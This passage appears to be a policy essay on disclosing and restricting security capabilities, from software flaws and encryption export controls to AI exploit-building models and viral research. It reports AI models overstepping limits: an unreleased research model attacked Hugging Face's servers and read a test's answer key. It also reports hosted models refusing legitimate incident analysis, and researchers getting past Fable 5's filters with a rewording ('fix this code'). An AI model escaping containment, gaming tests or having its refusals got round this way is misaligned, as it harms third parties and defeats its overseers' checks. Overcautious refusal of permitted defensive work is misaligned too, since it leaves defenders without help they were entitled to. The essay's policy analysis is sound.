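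RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined 207 flaws from a private group that developed exploits. Outsiders found and disclosed an average of 5.76 per cent of the flaws over a year, and less than 1 per cent over 90 days. An exploit and its underlying flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two separate parties reported the same flaw to the software's maker. They counted only serious flaws, except in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where they also included medium-severity flaws.

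| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures are revised from the paper's first version, which counted some duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had generated on its own. The correction lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

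The difference from RAND's estimate is larger over short periods. After three months, a second party had reported 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android ones, compared with RAND's figure of under 1 per cent.

Much of this difference probably comes from the kinds of flaw each study collected. RAND's came from people who wanted exploits that would keep working, so they had reason to choose flaws that were hard for others to find. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that someone had already reported, which are probably easier to find on average. About 60 per cent of RAND's flaws were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's, while all the software in the other study was open source. RAND also had reliable dates for only about 127 of its flaws (61 per cent), spread over 14 years.

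RAND's estimate is therefore the better guide to a spy agency's collection of flaws, while Herr and colleagues' estimate better fits flaws reported to a software maker. But both probably understate how often attackers rediscover a flaw, because an attacker who finds one normally tells nobody. Herr and colleagues also stop counting rediscoveries once a repair is public, since people then have little reason to report the flaw again. Records can miss earlier rediscoveries too. Two groups found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

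Even when outsiders are unlikely to find a given flaw, they are likely to find at least one in a large collection. An agency that keeps 50 flaws secret should expect outsiders to find about three of them within a year at RAND's rate, and 11 at the rate for Android. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that outsiders find at least one is about 95 per cent even at RAND's rate.

These figures also allow a rough check of Commey's assumption that a group looking for a substitute has the same chance of success every month. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report. This is partly an effect of when the counting stopped, but it is also consistent with people finding the same flaw at about the same time because they are using the same new tool or looking at the same new code. AI models are likely to make both more common.

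### EternalBlue and WannaCry

Outsiders can also learn of a secret flaw without rediscovering it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in the way Windows shares files over a network. It reportedly used the exploit for more than five years without telling Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. The agency apparently warned Microsoft after learning of the loss, and Microsoft released a repair on 14 March 2017.

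The Shadow Brokers published the EternalBlue exploit on 14 April. On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread, encrypting files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. Most of the infected hospital machines ran a version of Windows for which Microsoft had published a repair 59 days earlier. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The more destructive NotPetya attack in June, which they blamed on Russia, used the same exploit.

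Critics of secrecy can fairly point out that the NSA left Microsoft's users exposed for years by not reporting a flaw that the company could have repaired. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep such a flaw secret or report it. Herr and colleagues argue that officials should consider the risk that a flaw they keep secret will be stolen.

But the dates also suggest that in 2017 a finished exploit was much more useful to attackers than a repair from which they could have built one. From 14 March, any skilled attacker could have found the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of Windows, but the worm appeared only after the Shadow Brokers had published working code. One case can't prove that the code made the difference.

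Using a secret exploit can also reveal it to an adversary. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group it calls Buckeye had been using a version of some NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have captured them during an American attack. A sophisticated rival therefore probably had the secret well before the public did, while defenders still did not know about it.

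### When the repair gives the flaw away

In an experiment that Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2026, AI models used security repairs to build exploits for the flaws being repaired. The researchers chose 18 repairs to SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript from web pages. Each model received the changed lines of code, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating for the flaw, and working copies of the program from before and after the repair. The researchers removed the test that Mozilla's programmers had written for the flaw, because it would have shown how to trigger the flaw, and gave the models no internet access.

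A model first had to crash the old version without crashing the repaired one, which showed it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file outside the area where JavaScript is supposed to stay. Claude Mythos Preview crashed the program for 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes and the last in about three hours. It built exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour and all eight within about 12 hours.

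The researchers repeated the test on 21 flaws in the core of Windows. This was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program.

| Model | Firefox: crashes (of 18) | Firefox: exploits | Windows: crashes (of 21) | Windows: exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

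The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in computing charges, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered a crash with 13 of those.

These results don't mean that anyone could take over a Firefox user's computer in an hour. The researchers tested only the JavaScript engine, and a real attacker would also have to escape the browser's other protections. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. The times are the fastest of three attempts and are calculated as if the model worked on all the flaws at once. An attacker would also need to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

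Even so, exploits used to take much longer to develop. RAND's exploit developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, though for different flaws. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 published flaws. Mythos Preview would have had its first Firefox exploit within an hour of the repair appearing in the public source code, when users still had 18 days to wait for the new version.

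Project Zero's extra 30-day delay is based on the assumption that attackers need the technical details. If a model can work out those details from the repair, the delay protects users only from attackers without such a model. The delay is still useful as long as only experts or Anthropic's approved customers can do this. It will be much less useful once anyone can download an equally capable model for free.

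### More people finding the same flaws

AI also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret until it is repaired. In the mailing-list discussion that Coopersmith joined, Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing program Samba, wrote in May 2026 that his project had received more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security flaws. That is well above the 12.7 per cent that Herr and colleagues found.

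Some of the difference may have nothing to do with AI. Bagnall gave an impression rather than a count, and he included minor flaws, which people rediscover more often. Bugcrowd, a company that pays researchers to find flaws, told Herr and colleagues that duplicates made up 16.9 per cent of its most severe category and 28.1 per cent of the next. But several maintainers have noticed the same change since researchers began using AI models.

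The earlier invented example shows how this would change the best deadline. Suppose so many attackers find the flaw independently that users lose 4 units a day even while it is officially secret. The maker then has reason to repair it by day 60 whatever the deadline, and users lose 240 units whether or not anyone publishes. If a quarter of users could switch off the faulty feature, and would do so on hearing of the flaw, immediate publication would save up to 60 units. But AI could also help makers. If it cut the cost of a repair by three quarters, the maker would finish on day 30 and users' losses would fall by half.

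Data on actual attacks are less alarming than the experimental results. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) gives figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation. Of 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck traced to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent, about the usual rate for all flaws. Among exploited flaws, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80.

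Mandiant's numbers look much worse. DeepStrike's *Zero Day Exploit Statistics 2025* reports that Mandiant's average time to exploit fell from 32 days for 2021 and 2022 to five days for 2023, and most recently to minus seven, meaning the average first attack came a week before the repair. The two companies cover different sets of flaws and calculate different things. A few flaws that attackers used for months before a repair existed can pull an average below zero while barely changing a median. In VulnCheck's data, about 23 per cent of the exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day of disclosure. Keeping those flaws secret for longer would mainly have helped the attackers who already knew about them.

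The market for zero-day exploits won't necessarily collapse if they become cheaper to develop. RAND's summary of its research, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), attributes most of an exploit's price to its inherent value and the lack of supply, not to the labour of making it. AI will therefore lower prices mainly if it lets many more people sell exploits. Attackers who couldn't previously afford an exploit could then buy one.

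### Shorter secrets and faster repairs

Disclosure practice was changing before these experiments. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which maker and product the flaw affects and when the 90-day deadline expires. It doesn't describe the flaw, and it hasn't changed the length of the deadline. The aim is to alert companies that build someone else's component into their own products, as the booking-system firm did in the invoice example, so they are ready when the repair arrives.

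Attackers can also learn from that announcement where to look. In 2025 this probably didn't help them much, because knowing that a large program contains a serious flaw saves an expert little work. It helps more when an attacker can have a hundred copies of an AI model search the program overnight.

Mozilla now issues Firefox's small updates roughly once a week instead of monthly, which gives attackers less time to read a repair before users have it. Xiao and colleagues recommend going further and removing whole classes of flaw, for example by rewriting important components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors.

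Bagnall's message also contains a good argument against giving up secrecy for flaws found with AI, which some maintainers want to do. Because AI makes it easier to build an exploit from a repair, simultaneous release by everyone who ships the affected code matters more than before. If one Linux distributor publishes the repair on Monday and another on Friday, attackers can use Monday's repair against the second distributor's users until Friday. A few days of coordination can therefore be worthwhile even if the flaw is no longer much of a secret.

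A 90-day deadline is harder to defend than it used to be. It suits a flaw that few others will find and takes months to repair, such as a fault in a chip. For an ordinary programming error that any good model can find, a week or two of private notice followed by a simultaneous release looks more sensible. Volunteer maintainers may need help to meet that schedule, and a deadline they can't meet would expose users without speeding up the repair, as in the table.

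### How far a model resembles a flaw

Publicity more than doubles a maker's chance of releasing a repair, but that finding is weak evidence of what the threat of publishing a model would achieve. The threat would reach thousands of makers at once. A large company might respond by searching its code, but two volunteers under the same pressure might not have the money or time to do so.

Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that full disclosure brings attacks forward without increasing their number doesn't apply to published models either. Attackers abandon a flaw once enough users have repaired it, but they can keep a published model and use it against the next program. A closer comparison is the growth in attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found after flaws that a few attackers had been using quietly became widely known.

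A laboratory that withholds a model also can't plan on the years of secrecy that the NSA had, because open models are only four to seven months behind, by AISI's estimate. If RAND's yearly rate stayed constant, an outsider would take about 17 years on average to find a given flaw in a spy agency's collection, or about four years at the Android rate.

EternalBlue is the closest parallel to a set of model weights, because the Shadow Brokers published a working tool, not just a description of a flaw. Thieves who publish a laboratory's weights would likewise give attackers the capability at once, and defenders would have no head start unless the laboratory had already begun to help them. The NSA could have helped Microsoft at any time in those five years, but it would have lost the exploit by reporting the flaw. A laboratory, by contrast, can use its model to find flaws, report them to the software's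 makers, and still have the model.

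## Encryption export controls and their 2026 counterpart: what restriction cost defenders

The NSA kept EternalBlue secret so it could break into computers. For decades it also tried to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands so it could keep reading foreign messages. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, which makes it mainly a defender's tool. The restrictions burdened researchers first, then software companies and their customers, and some of the harm came 15 years after the government relaxed the rules.

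### Papers and patents

Until the 1970s almost all serious work on ciphers took place inside governments. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the IEEE, an American engineers' institute about to hold a conference on such work, to warn that speakers might need an arms-export licence to discuss it in front of foreigners. The NSA said he had written on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyers advised Hellman to present his students' papers himself, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

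In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent. His university protested, and the government withdrew the order within months. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then asked for talks with academics. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that authors send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but couldn't require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

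The NSA seldom objected to the papers it received, so voluntary review probably did defenders little harm. But one unwilling person could defeat it, as with Szilard's plan for uranium research. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students from 1977. Xerox agreed, but somebody passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

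### Weak keys for foreigners

The export rules did more damage. American law classified encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. From 1992, companies could get quick approval if they limited their products to 40-bit keys. Key length matters because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
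|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

The slower computers of 1995 could still break 40-bit encryption. That year a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines he had access to at work.

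The rules also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that browsers and servers use to set up a connection. That length isn't comparable to the 40-bit limit, because an eavesdropper can break such a public key by splitting one large number into its two prime factors, which is much quicker than trying every combination. Researchers first factored a 512-bit key of this kind in 1999, after months of work on about 300 computers.

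Because of US export controls, Netscape made a browser with 128-bit encryption for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. Americans had to show they were eligible to download the strong version, and many took the weak one to avoid the bother, so the controls left many Americans poorly protected too.

South Korea's information-security agency developed a substitute, a 128-bit cipher called SEED, in the late 1990s, partly because the browsers available to Koreans had such weak encryption. Korean banks delivered SEED through add-ons that ran only in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. As a result, customers depended on that browser for years after the American rules had changed, and got used to approving whatever software a website prompted them to install.

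### PGP and Bernstein

Individuals could get around the rules more easily than companies. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program that gave anyone strong encryption for e-mail, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. In the meantime, MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could export legally. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition and rebuilt the program.

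Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish a cipher he had written and a paper explaining it. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the US constitution. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing scheme was unlawful, but the court withdrew that decision so more of its judges could hear the case. They never did, because the government changed the rules in January 2000. Companies could then sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single technical review, and programmers could publish open-source encryption if they notified the government.

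By then foreign companies had filled much of the gap left by the export controls. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of them used strong ciphers. Anyone who badly wanted strong encryption could get it, and the people who went without were mostly those who used whatever came with their browser.

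### FREAK and Logjam

Servers had to support the weak export methods so that foreign browsers could connect to them. After 2000 nobody needed these methods, but many administrators left them switched on, and programmers left the code in place. In March 2015 researchers from INRIA, Microsoft and other institutions announced FREAK, an attack that used the export methods.

When a browser opens a secure page, it first sends the server a list of the encryption methods it can use. An attacker on the same network intercepts the list and replaces it with a request for export-grade encryption. If the server still supports this, it sends back a 512-bit key. The browser should reject the key because it requested stronger encryption, but a bug in Safari, Android's browser and others made them accept it. The attacker factors the key and can then read or alter the connection. By 2015, factoring a 512-bit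 key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers also kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could use a factored key for weeks.

University of Michigan scans found that 26.3 per cent of servers offering secure web pages were vulnerable to FREAK when it was announced. Among servers with certificates that browsers trusted, the share was 36.7 per cent. The NSA's public website was also vulnerable.

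Logjam, which Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), followed in May. It attacked the 512-bit export version of Diffie-Hellman key exchange and needed no browser bug, because the flaw was in the protocol. The server signed its weak key but not its choice of key-exchange method, so the browser could not tell that anyone had tampered with its request.

Most of the work in breaking this method depends on a prime number that servers can share, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of computing for that prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute. Of the million most popular websites, 8.4 per cent were vulnerable. In 2016 another attack, DROWN, exploited 40-bit export ciphers and left a third of all servers with secure web pages vulnerable.

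Browser makers and administrators could fix all three by removing the old methods. Still, for 15 years after the government relaxed the export controls, a policy meant to help the NSA read foreigners' traffic made it easier for anyone on a café's wireless network to read an American's traffic.

FREAK and Logjam are evidence against deliberately weakening a protective technology. They are less relevant to withholding a model's weights, which doesn't leave faulty code in other people's systems.

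### What the delay bought

The officials who ran the controls knew that foreign governments could build their own ciphers. A National Research Council committee, which reviewed American encryption policy in 1996 using classified briefings, described the controls' purpose as delaying the spread and use of strong encryption. Each year that most of the world's messages had little or no protection was another year of easy intelligence. Many targets, among them drug traffickers and minor officials, were too careless to seek out PGP but would have used strong encryption if their telephones had come with it.

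The same argument supports keeping a dangerous model from opportunistic attackers, and it is a good one. But the controls affected careless criminals and careless bank customers alike, because both relied on default settings. The committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them.

Outsiders can't measure what the agencies gained, because the successes are secret, but later spending gives some indication. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme costing about $250 million a year, part of which went on covertly weakening commercial encryption products. The NSA presumably valued the access it had lost, since it spent so much to recover it.

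The controls also explain only part of the delay in adopting encryption. Encrypted pages did not exceed half of all pages loaded by Firefox users until early 2017, 17 years after the controls were relaxed, so cost, inconvenience and indifference evidently held encryption back as well. This weakens both sides' arguments, because the controls may have given the agencies less intelligence, and deprived the public of less protection, than either side supposed.

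### Why an exploit-finding model is different

People who favor publishing AI models often cite this history, and it supports their case on several points. Determined foreigners found substitutes, but most honest users did not, and the restriction was hard to confine to its targets.

Encryption helps an attacker in only a limited way. A criminal can use it to hide plans or stolen files, which police took seriously in the 1990s, but not to break into someone else's computer. Encryption protects users as soon as both ends of a conversation have it. An AI model that finds and exploits software flaws, by contrast, can be used directly against other people, and it protects them only after someone has written a fix and they have installed it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes cybersecurity as a capability that can "empower attackers and defenders alike".

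The encryption controls are good evidence about who bears the burden of a restriction, but poor evidence about whether the restriction is justified. Restricting encryption gives up a great deal of protection to prevent a modest amount of concealment. Restricting an exploit-finding model could also give up a great deal of protection, but it could prevent many attacks.

### Intrusion software

A closer precedent comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some 40 countries, including the United States and most of Europe, to coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the control list, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

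The controls defined intrusion software as software designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections in order to take data or change how a program runs. They covered the systems that create, deliver or operate such software, and the technology for developing it. An exploit fits the definition, so a researcher who tells a foreign software maker how an exploit works is arguably exporting technology for developing one.

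When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, Google objected that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences to keep reporting and discussing security flaws. That year, HP withdrew from a Tokyo contest at which researchers demonstrate attacks on phones, because taking the results out of Japan was legally difficult. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, writes in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the 2013 wording accidentally put incident response and coordinated disclosure under export control. She belonged to the American expert group that spent years renegotiating it.

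In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose flaws or respond to incidents. The American rule, with a broader exception for defensive work, took effect only in March 2022. Some spyware vendors may have lost customers because of the controls, but the 2025 count of zero-days showed that the trade continued. Defenders waited four years for an exemption for work that the drafters had never meant to restrict.

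### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that blocked most security work, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of vetted defenders. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

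On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters. At least five other companies also called. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, the same source said, and the company did not do so. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night, whereas Netscape had been able to offer Americans a separate version.

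Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amodei had argued the bypass was narrow. Officials may also have acted on a suspicion, reported in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that a Chinese-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear how officials knew this. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

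### "Fix this code"

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Moussouris to review Amazon's report. By her account, the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test whether a repair works.

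Moussouris argues that this was ordinary defensive work and that blocking it would make the model worse at repairs. She has a point, but the work also helps attackers, because a test of a repair has to trigger the original flaw. In one case, Fable 5 went further and wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Weaker models could do at least some of what the bypass made possible. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested on the exploit produced the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

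Anthropic had a stake in that result, and Moussouris saw the report because Anthropic gave it to her. But the company says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new filters and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reported that he also said other agencies had not reviewed it, because the law did not require them to. The order gave no details of the danger.

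Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, see the dispute as one about measurement. There was no agreed way to measure how much a bypass adds to what public models can already do. Anthropic and its partners have since tried to provide one with a severity scale. On the public evidence, Amazon's technique gave attackers almost nothing new. Officials could still reasonably have worried that a filter that failed on a simple rewording would also fail to block something more dangerous. Anthropic replied that it had set the filter to block many harmless requests so that a minor bypass would reach only those, and that no tester had found a way to unlock the dangerous capabilities broadly.

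### Who lost access, and for how long

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Foreign defenders waited longest, and when the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its partners abroad.

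Ten days before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare suppliers. The order made no exception for foreigners whom Anthropic had vetted. But it did not cover Mythos Preview, which Glasswing's partners had been using since April, so most of them probably lost only the chance to use a better model.

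Many security companies employ foreigners. Even a ban limited to foreign nationals would have split their teams, according to an industry source in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable.

The suspension lasted 18 days. In the earlier example of maintainers who repair 20 old flaws a week with a model's help, a suspension of that length would delay about 50 repairs, or fewer if they switched to another model. The direct harm to defenders was therefore probably modest.

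Attackers' losses are harder to judge. They could already get the capability in Amazon's report from other models. For the rest of what Mythos 5 could do, the usual argument that attackers will find substitutes does not apply, because 18 days is too short. At the illustrative rate in Commey's model, only about 5 per cent of sophisticated attackers would find a substitute in that time. But unless attackers had a much better bypass or stolen access, they were using the model through Fable 5's filters. Vetted defenders had fewer filters, so they had more to lose. The order would have been worthwhile only if officials knew of a serious breach that they did not disclose.

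### A stricter filter and a disputed export

Some of the restriction's effects on defenders continued after the order was lifted. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests during routine programming and passes them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returning model scored 54.8 per cent on Mercor's own test of software work, about 10 points lower than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3 per cent, so Fable 5 had lost roughly half its lead. Fable 5's results on professional tasks outside programming hardly changed. The test doesn't measure security work directly, but repairing flaws is programming. Moussouris also complains in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*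 that the new filter obstructs defensive work.

The government may have lacked the power to issue the order. The encryption rules of the 1990s covered software that people copied and sent abroad, whereas users of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another on its answers. According to the essay, this is probably not enough, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export of the source code, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct that code from the program. The company Legion Legaltech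 challenged the order in court on 23 June.

The restriction was effective because Fable 5 was hosted. The government could not recall PGP, but within hours of the order nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, remarked that others can unplug infrastructure they control, and several European politicians called for AI systems of their own. If Europeans build their own systems or turn to Chinese open models, American restrictions will have encouraged substitutes, as the encryption controls did in the 1990s. There is little evidence of this so far.

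### Hugging Face in July

In the Hugging Face incident, a safeguard hindered a defender during an actual attack. In July 2026 an intruder uploaded a dataset to the company's platform and used it to make one of the company's servers run hidden commands. Over a weekend the intruder collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of machines. AI agents, programs that choose and carry out their own actions, did all of this without step-by-step human direction.

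Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. Hosted models then refused to analyse the intruder's actions because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' filters could not distinguish a person investigating an attack from a person carrying one out. The staff turned to GLM-5.2 instead and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

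A news report, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable. If the report is right, Fable refused only about two weeks after it returned with a stricter filter. That filter may not have caused the refusal, because the original one also blocked ambiguous security requests, and Opus refused too.

The intruder came from OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. Commey reports that OpenAI's investigation found an unreleased research model mainly responsible. The models reached Hugging Face's production database and read the answer key to a test called ExploitGym. Withholding a model from the public evidently doesn't protect outsiders if the laboratory fails to contain it.

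One incident proves that hosted safeguards can block urgent defensive work and that an open model can sometimes do the work instead, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost, and nobody ran the same investigation with a hosted model whose safeguards allowed the work. The company is also an unusual victim, with its own specialised computers and staff who run AI models for a living, whereas a clinic in the same position could not have set up GLM-5.2 over a weekend.

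The incident also does not show that publishing stronger models would help defenders more than attackers, since attackers can download GLM-5.2 too. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it.

Commey suggests that providers could also offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have checked, and log all use of it for later review. That would have got Hugging Face past the refusals, but it would not have solved the company's other problem, that the records referred to stolen credentials it did not want to send to anyone else.

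## Biology: withholding when no fix is ready

Coordinated disclosure works because a secret flaw stops mattering once people have installed the fix. When researchers find a way to make a virus more dangerous, there is often no fix. People stay susceptible until someone develops a vaccine or drug and health services deliver it, so nobody can say when the secrecy should end. Biologists have argued about this since 2001, mainly over four pieces of research on viruses. In each case critics wanted something withheld, but the researchers eventually published in full.

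### Mousepox and the 1918 virus

Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Canberra altered the mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice, a serious pest in Australia. The altered virus killed mice with natural resistance to mousepox and many vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and someone might try the same change on a virus that infects people.

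The researchers and their institutions consulted Australian defence officials before deciding to publish, and the *Journal of Virology* printed the full paper in February 2001. They argued that people needed the warning and that earlier papers already pointed the same way. The warning led to some defensive work. In 2003 a group at Saint Louis University made a similar virus and reported a combination of treatments that gave mice some protection. But a general announcement might have prompted the same work without disclosing which change to make.

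A committee of the US National Academies used the mousepox case to argue for an advisory board, and in 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board could recommend that authors leave something out, but it couldn't order them to.

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity got its first test in 2005. A team at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had rebuilt the live 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, using a genetic sequence that researchers had recovered from preserved tissue. Shortly before *Science* and *Nature* were due to print the papers on the sequence and the rebuilt virus, the health secretary asked the board to review them. The board voted unanimously for full publication, with an added statement about the work's value to public health. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote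 afterwards that he would have published regardless of the board's vote, unless the government had classified the work.

Supporters said researchers could use the virus to learn what had made the 1918 strain so lethal and to test drugs and vaccines against it. They were partly right. After a related virus caused the 2009 pandemic, researchers found that the 2009 vaccine protected mice against the 1918 virus. A vaccine therefore exists, and many people have some immunity, so the published sequence is less dangerous than it seemed in 2005. But this was partly luck. The tests also required the virus itself, which only a few high-security laboratories held, so they don't prove that everyone needed the sequence.

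### The board's reversal on H5N1

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That year, two research groups with US government funding each submitted a paper describing an altered virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

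In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the general findings but leave out the methods and the specific mutations. It had never asked for this before. The government agreed, and promised to find a way to give the missing details to people who needed them. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary halt to such experiments. They expected the halt to last 60 days, but it lasted a year.

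At the end of March the board changed its mind. It voted unanimously for full publication of a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The authors had clarified their results, and Fouchier explained that, contrary to what many people had understood, ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. Health officials said that laboratories monitoring bird flu could look for the mutations. The board had also received a classified briefing. Michael Osterholm, a member who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting's organisers had chosen speakers who favoured publication.

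The reversal also happened because the government had not found a workable way to share the details selectively. Nobody had agreed who would choose the recipients. The recipients would have included health laboratories in many countries, among them countries that had supplied virus samples and expected to benefit from the research. American export rules exempt research that scientists share openly, so if the details were withheld from the public, sending them to a foreign laboratory could have required a licence. Freedom-of-information requests might also have forced the government to release the details.

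Even with good vetting, the secret would have been hard to keep among so many laboratories, and Fouchier had already presented some of his results at a conference in Malta. In February, a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva that included many influenza experts had concluded that publishing in full after a delay was better than publishing in part.

Kawaoka's paper appeared in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*, and he applied under protest.

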